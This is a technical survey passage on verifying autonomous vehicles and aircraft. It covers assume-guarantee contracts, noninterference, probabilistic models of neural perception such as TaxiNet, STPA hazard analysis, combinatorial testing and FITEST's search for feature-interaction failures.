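Narter and colleagues avoid the circle because their supervisor guarantees that it will command motion again and again, and this guarantee depends on the road rather than on the vehicle. They assume that there will repeatedly be moments with neither urgent nor warning conditions. An earlier model by other researchers assumed only that each type of condition would repeatedly end, so the two could alternate forever and the car would never move.

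### How engineers find a missing assumption

Rushby points out that teams often design components without knowing about each other's work, so it takes luck or "unusual prescience" for their assumptions and guarantees to fit. When a proof of the whole fails, the cause may be hard to find. Whalen gives a counterexample from an aircraft with two flight guidance systems, in which a pitch command jumps from 0.74 to −4.26 in a single step. Every listed component assumption holds throughout, so some guarantee must be too weak, but the trace does not show which one.

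One remedy is to design a component first and then calculate its weakest environment, the least demanding assumption under which it still works. The braking proof used the 2-metre accuracy only once, to infer that a report above 35 metres means a true gap above 33, so it is enough to assume that the perception component never reports more than 35 metres when the true gap is 33 or less. An error of 50 metres at a range of 200 would then be harmless, and so would any underestimate.

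The weaker assumption is easier to satisfy, but it allows a perception component that always reports zero. A car with that component brakes constantly and never hits the vehicle ahead. The weakest assumption for one guarantee ensures only that guarantee, so an engineer who wants to prevent needless braking has to write a second guarantee.

For a component with a finite number of states, an algorithm called L* can learn the assumption automatically. It uses a model checker to test whether the component stays safe under particular sequences of events, and builds a candidate assumption from the results. The model checker then tests whether the component is safe whenever the candidate holds, and whether the component's real surroundings satisfy the candidate. If either test fails, it produces a counterexample, which either exposes a real fault or is used to correct the candidate. Dardik and Kang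 (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, trace this line of research to a 2003 paper by Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu. They add that such techniques generally do not apply to designs with an unlimited number of participants, such as a protocol that must work for any number of computers.

L* needs a finished component. Rushby's search on the self-checking pair, described in the previous section, works earlier in a design. His model compares the pair with an ideal processor that never fails, and it does not specify what the processors calculate, so the search covers every possible calculation. In the braking example, with a true gap of 30 metres and a rule to brake below 40, the four cases that Rushby had to exclude look like this:

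- Both processors are faulty, and both wrongly decide not to brake.
- Both processors work, but the connection sends them two different wrong distances, as in the earlier example.
- The connection sends the correct 30 to a faulty processor, which wrongly decides not to brake, and 60 to a working one, which reaches the same decision.
- The connection sends 60 to both processors.

Each assumption is the negation of one of these cases. If the assumption is that the processors never both receive the same wrong distance, the hazard is that they do. Finding an assumption therefore also identifies a hazard, and Rushby calls assumption discovery the dual of hazard analysis, in which safety engineers search for ways a system can cause harm.

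Rushby considers the first and third cases on the list improbable because each needs two faults at once. Sending the inputs to the checker removes the second case but does not help in the last, where the inputs match, so anyone who uses such a pair has to deal with the last case separately.

Once Rushby had added all four assumptions, the model checker could prove that the pair works. The proof has an advantage over a list of hazards from a meeting because it shows that no other case exists in the model. But it covers only the property he asked about, so if the pair also drained the battery, the search would not have detected it.

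### Why "nothing else changes" is harder to prove

An engineer can check "the gap stays above 1 metre" by looking at a single run, but checking "nothing else changes" requires comparing runs. Suppose the car brakes automatically and a driver behind it skids. A recording of that run does not show whether the braking caused the skid. The engineer has to compare it with another run in which the traffic is the same but the car brakes more gently. The contracts described so far cannot express this comparison, because they accept or reject each behaviour on its own.

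Noninterference is a well-studied property of the same kind from computer security. A system that handles secret and public data has this property if its public outputs reveal nothing about its secret inputs. If the system makes no random choices, two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs must produce identical public outputs. If it makes random choices, the set of possible public outputs must be the same for both secret inputs.

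Two components can each have this property and lose it when they are connected. Daryl McCullough gave a well-known example in the late 1980s, which works roughly as follows. Two machines receive secret messages and also send their own at random times. Each counts all the secret messages it has sent or received and, at a common signal, publishes whether the count is odd or even. Someone who watches one machine and sees "odd" learns nothing about the messages that came in, because the random number of outgoing messages could have made the count odd or even regardless.

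Suppose the machines are now connected so that each receives everything the other sends, while the first can also receive messages from outside. A message between the machines raises both counts by one, but a message from outside raises only the first machine's count. If the machines exchange three messages and nothing arrives from outside, both publish "odd". If one message also arrives from outside, the first machine counts four and publishes "even", while the second still publishes "odd". Comparing the two answers reveals whether the number of outside messages was odd or even, although neither machine revealed this on its own.

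Side effects can behave the same way. While some of the remote assistants in San Francisco were free, comparing runs with and without one robotaxi's request would have shown no effect on anyone else. But requests from hundreds of cars together delayed other cars and the hotline. So proving that each component leaves its surroundings unchanged does not prove that the whole system does.

One partial remedy is a stricter property, proposed by McCullough, that still holds when components are connected. Another is partitioning, which Rushby notes can be enough by itself when no information may flow between two parts. But many secure systems have to let some information through after a program called a sanitizer has removed the secrets. Partitioning ensures that nothing bypasses the sanitizer, but someone still has to verify that the sanitizer removes the secrets. A third partial remedy, a theory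 called hypercontracts, extends contracts to comparisons between runs. Narter and colleagues group it with theories that define composition mathematically, which leaves open how a tool would compute the composition.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) applies contracts to a larger design, an aircraft that drives itself from the gate to the runway. The aircraft has to follow the centre line of the taxiway, stop before the hold-short lines painted at intersections, and stay within speed and acceleration limits. A route generator chooses a path on the airport map. A trajectory generator turns the path into positions and speeds, a trajectory follower steers and brakes, and a state estimator works out where the aircraft is.

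Pinto and colleagues split the contract for the whole in three steps. They first separated the route generator from everything below it, then separated the trajectory generator from the control loop, and finally divided the control loop into the follower, the estimator and the environment. Each step requires checking that the parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the contract they replace, and that each part's assumption follows from the overall assumption and the other parts' guarantees.

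Position errors add up in these proofs. If the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the aircraft's true position and the follower keeps the estimate within 1 metre of the planned path, the aircraft is within 1.5 metres of the path. The number of hold-short lines differs from route to route, so Pinto and colleagues again used induction, this time over sections of the route. They showed that the contract holds for a route without hold-short lines, and that if it holds for n lines, it also holds for n + 1. This works because the aircraft ends each section standing still and with a limited position error, as the next section requires.

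Pinto and colleagues wanted to find out what the method lacks, and they list six research needs. Two of these concern effort. Building the models is slow and takes experts in formal methods, so they want libraries of ready-made models for things like maps and routes. They also want standard architectures, because a new requirement can force a redesign. For example, if the aircraft had to avoid unexpected obstacles, it might have to stop in the middle of a section. The simple signals that report a finished section would no longer be enough, and the engineers might have to rebuild the whole set of models.

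Engineers also need tools that explain their results, because a solver's answer is no longer easy to relate to the original problem. The induction for this aircraft also worked only because the designers built it by hand. A general method would need what Pinto and colleagues call higher-order contracts, which take other contracts as parameters. They also ask for probabilistic contracts, because a camera-based component can fulfil its contract only with some probability. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) has since extended this kind of contract to models with unknown probabilities.

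Formally combining the proofs matters most for finding hidden interactions. Pinto and colleagues checked the order of events and the content of the data separately, with different tools, and never formally combined the results. Both proofs could therefore hold even if, for example, a route arrived at the right moment but started from an outdated position.

### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, argues in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) that verification is seriously limited because automated methods work on a model of the complete system. Despite intensive research, he writes, nobody had managed to infer a system's properties from those of its components automatically and "at reasonable computational cost".

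He also argues that a faithful model has to include the critical events that could disrupt the system, and that their number grows very quickly as systems become more complex and open. He cites a list of 28 skills that a self-driving car needs, such as responding to a police officer who is directing traffic, and considers it practically impossible to break them down into formal properties. He recommends verifying small systems where this is feasible, and otherwise designing systems to be correct by construction or to adapt while they run.

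Tools have since automated part of what Sifakis found missing. Pacti calculates the contract of a whole system from the contracts of its parts, at first only for contracts made of linear inequalities. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti as the basis of a method for tracing faults. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to contracts about time. Their calculation avoids an exact method that can require exponentially more computation as problems grow, but its results may be more cautious than necessary. In experiments on artificial examples, the amount of computation it needed depended mainly on the number of internal variables to remove and the number of "again and again" conditions. An exact method was faster on some of these examples and slower on others.

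But Pacti starts from contracts that people have written. It does not check whether a real camera meets its contract, and it cannot add a condition that nobody thought of.

Dardik and Kang tested a method that goes further, because it also proves that the components fulfil their contracts. It looks for inductive invariants, which are statements that are true at the start, stay true after every step the system can take, and imply that the system is safe. Finding one for a large system is hard, so Dardik and Kang look for a smaller one for each component and join the results. Their first test was two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. An existing tool took 34.82 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol, and 15.44, 30.43 and 6.13 seconds for its three components. Running the three searches at once therefore saves about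 4 seconds, but running them one after another takes 52 seconds, which is longer than searching the whole protocol.

The second test was an industrial protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of data consistent. The tool failed on the complete protocol. After Dardik and Kang divided it into three components, the tool succeeded on one, and they had to find the invariants for the other two by hand. Dividing the protocol still shortened the proofs, from 1,686 steps for the whole to 372 for the three components together. In both tests, Dardik and Kang divided the system and wrote the contracts themselves. They leave automating this work to future research.

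Sifakis's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, but it still applies. Computers can now combine contracts in several useful languages and sometimes find the proofs for the components. People still choose the components and write most of the contracts. The evidence that this approach reduces the work of verification comes from a few small or artificial cases. None of these tests involved a complete self-driving car.

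Sifakis has since applied his own recommendation to such cars. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) divide the task by traffic situation, such as overtaking or crossing a junction with traffic lights. They prove that if an autopilot drives safely in each type of situation, it drives safely in any sequence of them, provided that the transitions meet some easily checked conditions. The result assumes that driving consists of a given set of operations, so the proof would not cover a junction full of robotaxis waiting for remote staff unless that fit one of the listed situations.

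## What can be proved when a component is a neural network?

The braking proof in the previous section relied on a perception component that reports the distance to within 2 metres. A radar's maker can promise a figure like that. A camera, however, usually passes its images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on many examples. Engineers can measure how often such a network errs, but they have no general way to prove the limit on its error that the braking proof requires.

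### Why a camera network resists proof

Neural networks are hard to verify partly because they and their inputs are so large. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of only 224 × 224 pixels can take about 10^362,000 different values. The networks that process such images may have millions or billions of weights. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, point out that verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

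Networks are also sensitive to tiny changes in their input. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make a network read a red traffic light as green. So a correct answer on one image is only weak evidence that the network will be right about other images that look the same to a person.

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would not know what to prove about a network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Hsieh gives the example of lane markings, whose pixels change with the light, the road surface and the colour of the paint. Engineers can, however, write a requirement for the controller, such as "full braking at a reported distance of 35 metres or less".

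Hsieh avoids the problem by treating the camera and the network as one component. This component takes the true state of the world as input and outputs an estimate of it, so "correct" means the estimate is close to the true state. The specification no longer mentions pixels, but someone still has to determine the true state for every test image, for example by measuring the distance to a parked van.

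In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues sort the research into three groups. Some researchers verify the network itself, some put a contract around it, and others replace it with a table of error probabilities.

### Verifying the network itself

The 2018 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues reports proofs about a collision avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong right turn. The researchers grouped inputs with the same correct answer into clusters, drew a region around each cluster, and used a solver to check whether the network gives that answer at every point in the region. They proved that it does in 125 regions, and in another 52 they proved only that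 it never gives particular wrong answers. They also found inputs for which a network recommends a strong right turn although there is no conflict.

A proof like this covers every point in a region, which no test can do, but it doesn't cover points outside that region. It is also much easier for a network with five inputs than for one that takes camera images, since a colour photograph of 360 × 200 pixels has 216,000 inputs. A region around a photograph contains only images whose pixels differ slightly from it, so a photograph of the same street an hour later, with longer shadows, may lie far outside.

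*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) replaces small pixel changes with geometric changes to objects in the scene, which are closer to what happens on a road. The method calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel over all the permitted changes. It then carries these limits through the controller and the equations of motion to bound where the system can go next. The result covers only the changes that the engineers specify.

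### Putting a contract around it

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues also sketched how proofs about regions of images could support a claim about a whole vehicle. Their car must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light turns red. Under one contract, the car stops in time if the network outputs red. The other contract lists the regions in which the network provably outputs the right colour. The assume-guarantee rule combines the two. The claim doesn't cover images outside these regions, so the car also needs a check that detects them while driving and takes a safe action. The example is an illustration and doesn't include a proof for a real camera network.

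Later researchers started instead with what the rest of the system needs. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, which estimates still let the controller keep the system safe. The weak assumption in the previous section has this form, since it requires a reported gap of 35 metres or less whenever the true gap is 33 metres or less. An engineer can prove that the car is safe with any perception component that meets this contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

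These proofs still depend on whether the real network meets the contract. Engineers check this on labelled data, because the network and its surroundings are too complex for a proof. Suppose the camera breaks the braking contract on 3 images in 1,000. Isolated errors might be harmless, since the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but several in a row could cause a crash. Watson and colleagues object that a contract provides no measure of how safe the system is when a component fails to meet it.

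### Replacing it with a table of errors

The third approach is to accept that the network makes errors and count them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line from a photograph. The researchers divided the distance into five bands and the angle into three, which gives 15 states. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

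They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 photographs with known true states and counted its answers. A table of such counts is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet is correct with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, and outputs "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The resulting table, a probabilistic abstraction of perception, replaces the camera and the network in the analysis. Its size depends on the number of states, so a network with a thousand times as many weights would give a table of the same size.

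### The closed loop as a Markov chain

A Markov chain lists the states a system can be in and gives, for each one, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, however the system got there. To build the chain for the aircraft, the researchers combine the table with the controller and the equations of motion. If α(s)(y) is the probability of the estimate y in the true state s, g(y) is the controller's command, and f gives the next state, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

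P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s)(y) over every y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

The published figures are enough to work out one row by hand. When an aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position correctly with probability 0.842 and its heading correctly with probability 0.675. The model treats the two errors as independent. Over all combinations of estimates, the controller keeps straight on with probability 0.61, steers right with probability 0.27 and steers left with probability 0.12. About 0.045 of the 0.61 comes from double errors that cancel, mostly when TaxiNet places the aircraft to the right of the line but pointing left. The network's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how the aircraft moves.

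A model checker can then calculate the probability that the aircraft fails within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took Păsăreanu and colleagues less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### One model for each condition

Watson and colleagues divided the taxiway photographs into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly on 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The matrix above combines both groups and gives 70 per cent, which is too low for day and too high for night.

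Darkness also changes the kind of error TaxiNet makes. Among bright images of a centred, straight aircraft, it classifies 964 correctly and 44 as "pointing left". Among dark ones, it classifies 499 correctly and 621 as "pointing left". In the 2023 model, this mistake makes the controller steer right, so darkness should push the aircraft to the right. The results fit this explanation: over 20 steps in the dark, the aircraft fails with a probability between 0.27 and 0.40 if it starts on the far left, and between 0.51 and 0.83 if it starts on the far right.

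Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table and Markov chain for each condition. They call a condition together with a number of steps a scenario, and summarise each scenario as a pair (A, b). The matrix A gives the probability of ending in each state without failing, for each starting state. The vector b gives the probability of having failed by then. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

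(A₁, b₁); (A₂, b₂) = (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

In words, the system either fails in the first scenario, or gets through it to some state and fails in the second from there.

Here is an invented example with only two states, centred and off-centre. The middle two columns are A and the last column is b.

| Scenario and starting state | Ends centred | Ends off-centre | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, from centred | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
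| Bright, from off-centre | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Dark, from centred | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dark, from off-centre | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For an aircraft that starts off-centre, the two orders give these probabilities of failure:

- Bright, then dark: 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.15
- Dark, then bright: 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.228

A bright stretch at the start gives the aircraft a chance to return to the centre line before the light fades. When the aircraft starts on the centre line, both orders give 0.0655, so a test programme that always started there would not reveal that the order matters.

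### What the two case studies found

For the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues joined two scenarios of 20 steps each and calculated the worst-case probability of failure. Each row describes where the aircraft starts with a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise, it may start anywhere.

| Start | Bright throughout | Bright, then dark | Dark, then bright | Dark throughout | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
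| Centred and straight | 0.030 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.307 |
| Near the centre | 0.099 | 0.371 | 0.570 | 0.694 | 0.462 |
| Far right | 0.215 | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.613 | 0.399 |

The last column uses a mix of the bright and dark photographs, as if the light changed at random from one step to the next. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the mixed risk is ten times the risk of a bright journey and little more than half the risk of a dark one. Most of the 0.030 failure probability for the bright journey comes from the one start in ten that may be anywhere, because an aircraft that starts exactly centred and straight fails with probability 0.009.

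The second study simulates an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. A small network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 laser measurements. The conditions are the segments of the track (left turn, right turn and straight), and the car fails if it hits the edge or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. The controller is safe on any sequence of segments if the estimates are perfect and the car starts pointing forward, so checking the controller with true positions would find nothing wrong.

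With the network in the loop and a good start, the car fails with probability 0.069 on a track of four right turns and 0.338 on a track of four left turns. On a track with a right turn, two straights and then a left turn, the probability is 0.514, even though there is only one left turn. Replacing that left turn with a right turn lowers it to 0.060. The risk on a left turn evidently depends on how the car comes out of the segments before it, which a separate score for each kind of segment would not show.

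Building the summaries took about 80 seconds for the aircraft and 361 seconds for the car. Computing all the worst-case figures then took less than 0.2 seconds in total. PRISM, an established model checker, took 7 seconds to analyse two bright scenarios as a single block, but 482 seconds for 64 of them. Composition therefore saves time only when engineers analyse long journeys or many different ones. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high failure probabilities literally, because both models are heavily simplified.

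### Journeys of unknown order and length

An engineer rarely knows in advance which conditions a system will meet, or in what order. Watson and colleagues' acceleration rule handles this with a starting condition φ, such as "the aircraft is off-centre with probability at most 0.3". The engineer proves two things about every scenario on the list. If φ holds at the start, the scenario fails with probability at most ε. If the scenario does not fail, φ holds again at the end. Any k scenarios, in any order, then fail with probability at most

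1 − (1 − ε)^k

In the invented example, if the condition just mentioned, φ, holds at the start, the dark scenario fails with probability at most 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095. If it does not fail, the aircraft is off-centre with probability at most 0.28, so φ holds again. Both limits are lower for the bright scenario, so ε = 0.095 is valid for both scenarios. A sequence of ten scenarios, in any order, therefore fails with probability at most 0.63. Without the starting condition, the engineer would have to use the worst single entry, 0.20, and the limit would be 0.89.

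For TaxiNet, the rule gives ε = 0.306 with bright and dark in any order, so the limit is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. For the racing car, ε is 0.74 with all three kinds of segment and 0.13 without left turns. On straights alone it is zero, so the modelled car never fails on them. For any ε above zero, the limit approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, and after enough scenarios it is no longer useful to the engineer. The rule is most useful for showing which conditions to keep the system out of, such as left turns for this car.

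### Errors that persist from one step to the next

The Markov chain draws a new estimate at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the true state and the condition, an assumption that Watson and colleagues state. But real errors often have causes that last. Suppose the camera in the braking car misses the vehicle ahead in 10 per cent of images, and the car crashes only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all five images in any particular run is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the camera instead misses every image of one vehicle in ten, perhaps because white vans disappear against a bright sky, its confusion matrix is the same but the car crashes into one vehicle in ten.

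The same assumption affects a safeguard in the 2023 study, a check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to reject images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 17.9 per cent of the photographs, so if rejections were independent, ten in a row would occur about 3 times in 100 million. But if dirt on the lens caused the first rejection, the next nine images would probably be rejected too.

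Designers can remove part of the problem by treating a lasting cause as a separate condition, as Watson and colleagues did with light. This can matter considerably, since their pooled figure is 0.307 if the light changes at random at every step and 0.551 if the darkness lasts. The remedy works only if someone knows the cause. For example, an engineer must notice the pattern with a white van against a bright sky before giving that condition its own table.

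### Data that do not represent the road

A table can also be wrong because it comes from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 photographs, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. But if the photographs are independent, the formula in the first section gives an upper bound of about 0.33 per cent on the error rate, at 99.9 per cent confidence. In the 2023 study, calculating how such uncertainty affects the probability of failure exceeded a two-hour limit for anything beyond four steps.

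Coarse states cause another error. Suppose one state covers all gaps from 20 to 25 metres, and the camera detects the vehicle ahead with probability 0.99 at 20 metres and 0.80 at 25. The average may be about 0.90, which is too optimistic for a car that enters this state at 25 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both problems by replacing each probability with an interval and using a statistical model to estimate how detection varies within a state. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the safety of the system. In a simulated braking car with a real object detector, their estimates were cautious, while simpler methods sometimes overstated safety.

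The error-rate intervals still come from data collected in one environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) adds a test for a new one. Engineers collect fresh data there and calculate the probability 1 − γ that the true error rates lie within the old intervals. If the old model is safe with probability at least 1 − β, they can conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

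Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a target. In four runs without any change, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the target's estimated position had a constant error, the confidence was zero and the agent's success rate ranged from 3 to 51 per cent. The method clearly separates these cases, but they are easy to separate because every added error was at least 2.45 units, more than the permitted distance from the target. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model. Their theorem applies to the lowest confidence over all states, but they report the median, so nearly half of the states could have a lower confidence than the one reported.

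The safety figure also depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the space. Peper and colleagues could prove only that the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.036 when they used squares of side 1.0, but they could prove at least 0.9998 for the same agent with squares of side 0.5. A low figure may therefore reflect a coarse model more than a dangerous system. Intervals also do not solve the problem of lasting errors, because this model too draws the environment afresh at every step.

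### Conditions that nobody listed

Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to list the conditions and supply data for each. The acceleration rule then covers bright and dark in any order, but it does not cover a wet taxiway that reflects the runway lights. Dusk is also a problem because it lies between the two conditions and changes gradually. The researchers leave such continuous changes to future work.

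Peper and colleagues' test can show that a wet taxiway does not fit the old model if someone collects images on one. A perception contract has the advantage that it need not mention the weather, because the proof holds wherever the network meets the contract. But the evidence that the network meets the contract comes from the conditions in which engineers took the test images.

A table is also limited to the states its designers chose. The TaxiNet model contains only position and heading, and its only failures are leaving the taxiway and turning too far. If constant corrections in the dark slowed the aircraft and held up the traffic behind it, the Markov chain would have no state for the delay.

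## How can interactions that nobody specified be found before deployment?

Any model can omit an interaction. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft, for example, omits delays. Engineers therefore also need methods that look for interactions nobody has described. They can go through each controller's possible commands on paper, or run many combinations of conditions in a simulator until something goes wrong. Each method requires some prior knowledge, which limits the interactions it can find.

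### Going through the commands on paper

Leveson, who considers safety a property of the whole system, developed a hazard analysis to match, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to anyone on the road, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what information comes back. In the braking car, the driver, the cruise control and the emergency braking controller can all command the brakes.
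3. They take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command.

Here is the third step for one command of the braking car, travelling at 20 metres per second:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | The car hits a stationary vehicle | The car brakes for a steel plate, and the driver behind hits it | Braking starts less than 29 m from the vehicle ahead, and the car hits it | The brakes release while the car is still closing on the vehicle ahead |

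From the last cell, the engineers derive the requirement that the controller must hold the command until the car stops. In the fourth step, they work out why it might not. Heavy spray could make the reported distance jump, as in the earlier example. Or the cruise control could send an acceleration command because the road sign allows a higher speed, and the brakes could obey whichever command came last. No component has failed in the second scenario, so a list of possible component failures would not include it.

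The driver behind appears in the table only because the analysts listed injury to anyone on the road as a loss. If they had listed only collisions with the vehicle ahead, the second cell would probably be empty. The drawing matters just as much, because the analysts consider only the commands that appear in it.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which is similar to the braking car. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the ways each component can fail. Both methods found hazards of every type, but FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more faulty interactions between components. This single case study suggests that STPA has a modest advantage for finding interactions but does not replace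 FMEA.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Testers can also choose conditions systematically, without first working out why a combination might be dangerous. Suppose a braking test has ten factors, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0), such as rain, darkness or a motorcycle ahead. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors at a time. For pairs, six tests are enough:

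| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every factor is present in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two factors share the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two factors are present together at least once. Because the groups differ, each factor is also present without the other at least once. Both are absent in test 1.

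Suppose A is rain, B is darkness and J is a motorcycle ahead. The tests include each pair of these conditions, but never all three together. If the camera misses motorcycles only when it is both dark and raining, all six tests pass. Six tests will always leave some gaps like this, because three factors have eight combinations and six tests can cover at most six.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failure reports for four kinds of software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97 per cent of the failures in medical devices, 93 per cent in a NASA database, 76 per cent in a web browser and 70 per cent in a web server. No failure needed more than six. These figures support testing small groups of factors, but none of the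 four systems drove a car, and the figures cover only failures that somebody had already found. A failure that needs seven conditions is rarer and harder to diagnose, so it is less likely to appear in such reports.

Interactions among larger groups of functions do occur in braking systems. DeVries (2017), in *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques to Address the Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an example with three functions. DeVries also points out that the growing number of combinations increases both the computing time and the work of the engineers who have to assess the results.

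Combinatorial testing requires a list of factors and their values. Rain can be listed as present or absent, but a pedestrian's speed can take any value in a range, and a collision may occur only within a narrow part of that range. Testers can divide the range into a few steps or let a program search it.

### FITEST: searching for an overridden command

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST, a program that searches for harmful interactions between driving functions. This search is a form of falsification, which means automatically looking for an input that makes a system violate its specification.

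The method was tested on SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. SafeDrive has four functions. Cruise control follows the vehicle ahead, sign recognition applies traffic rules, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for other obstacles. All four can command the brakes and the throttle, and their commands sometimes conflict. For example, cruise control may accelerate to follow the vehicle ahead while pedestrian protection brakes for someone stepping onto the road. An integration component compares the commands at every time step and selects which to pass on.

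Giving priority to pedestrian protection resolves that conflict, but in other conflicts the right priority depends on the situation. Suppose the vehicle ahead speeds up to cross a junction as the light is about to turn red. Sign recognition should take priority if the car can stop safely, and cruise control should take priority otherwise. Whether the car can stop safely depends on factors such as its speed, the weather and the distance to the vehicle behind. The engineers at IEE had written two sets of rules for such conflicts, so there were two versions of SafeDrive to test.

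Each test is a short simulated scene with the car, one vehicle ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. FITEST can vary their positions and speeds, the direction the pedestrian walks, and the fog's density. The complete software runs in a closed loop with the simulator, and a scene can take a few minutes to compute.

A random search would waste most of these minutes on scenes in which nothing happens. FITEST therefore gives each scene a score that falls as the scene gets closer to an interaction failure. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues define a separate score for each pair of a branch in the integration component's code and a safety requirement. A branch is one of the paths that the program can take at a condition. At each time step, the score is

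- B + 2, if the branch does not run;
- U + 1, if the branch runs, but the integration component does not replace the responsible function's command with a less safe one;
- F, if it does.

B measures how far the scene is from running the branch, U how far it is from an unsafe override, and F how far it is from violating the requirement. Because these distances have different units, FITEST converts each distance x to x / (x + 1), which is always below 1. A scene's score is its lowest value at any step.

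Here is how the score works for the requirement not to hit a pedestrian, with invented figures and counting only the brakes:

| What happens in the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| The branch never runs | Above 2 |
| Pedestrian protection commands 40% braking, and the integration component applies 60% | 1 + 20/21 ≈ 1.95 |
| Pedestrian protection commands 80%, the integration component applies 40%, and the car passes 3 m from the pedestrian | 3/4 = 0.75 |
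| The same override, and the car passes at 0.5 m | 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 |
| The same override, and the car hits the pedestrian | 0 |

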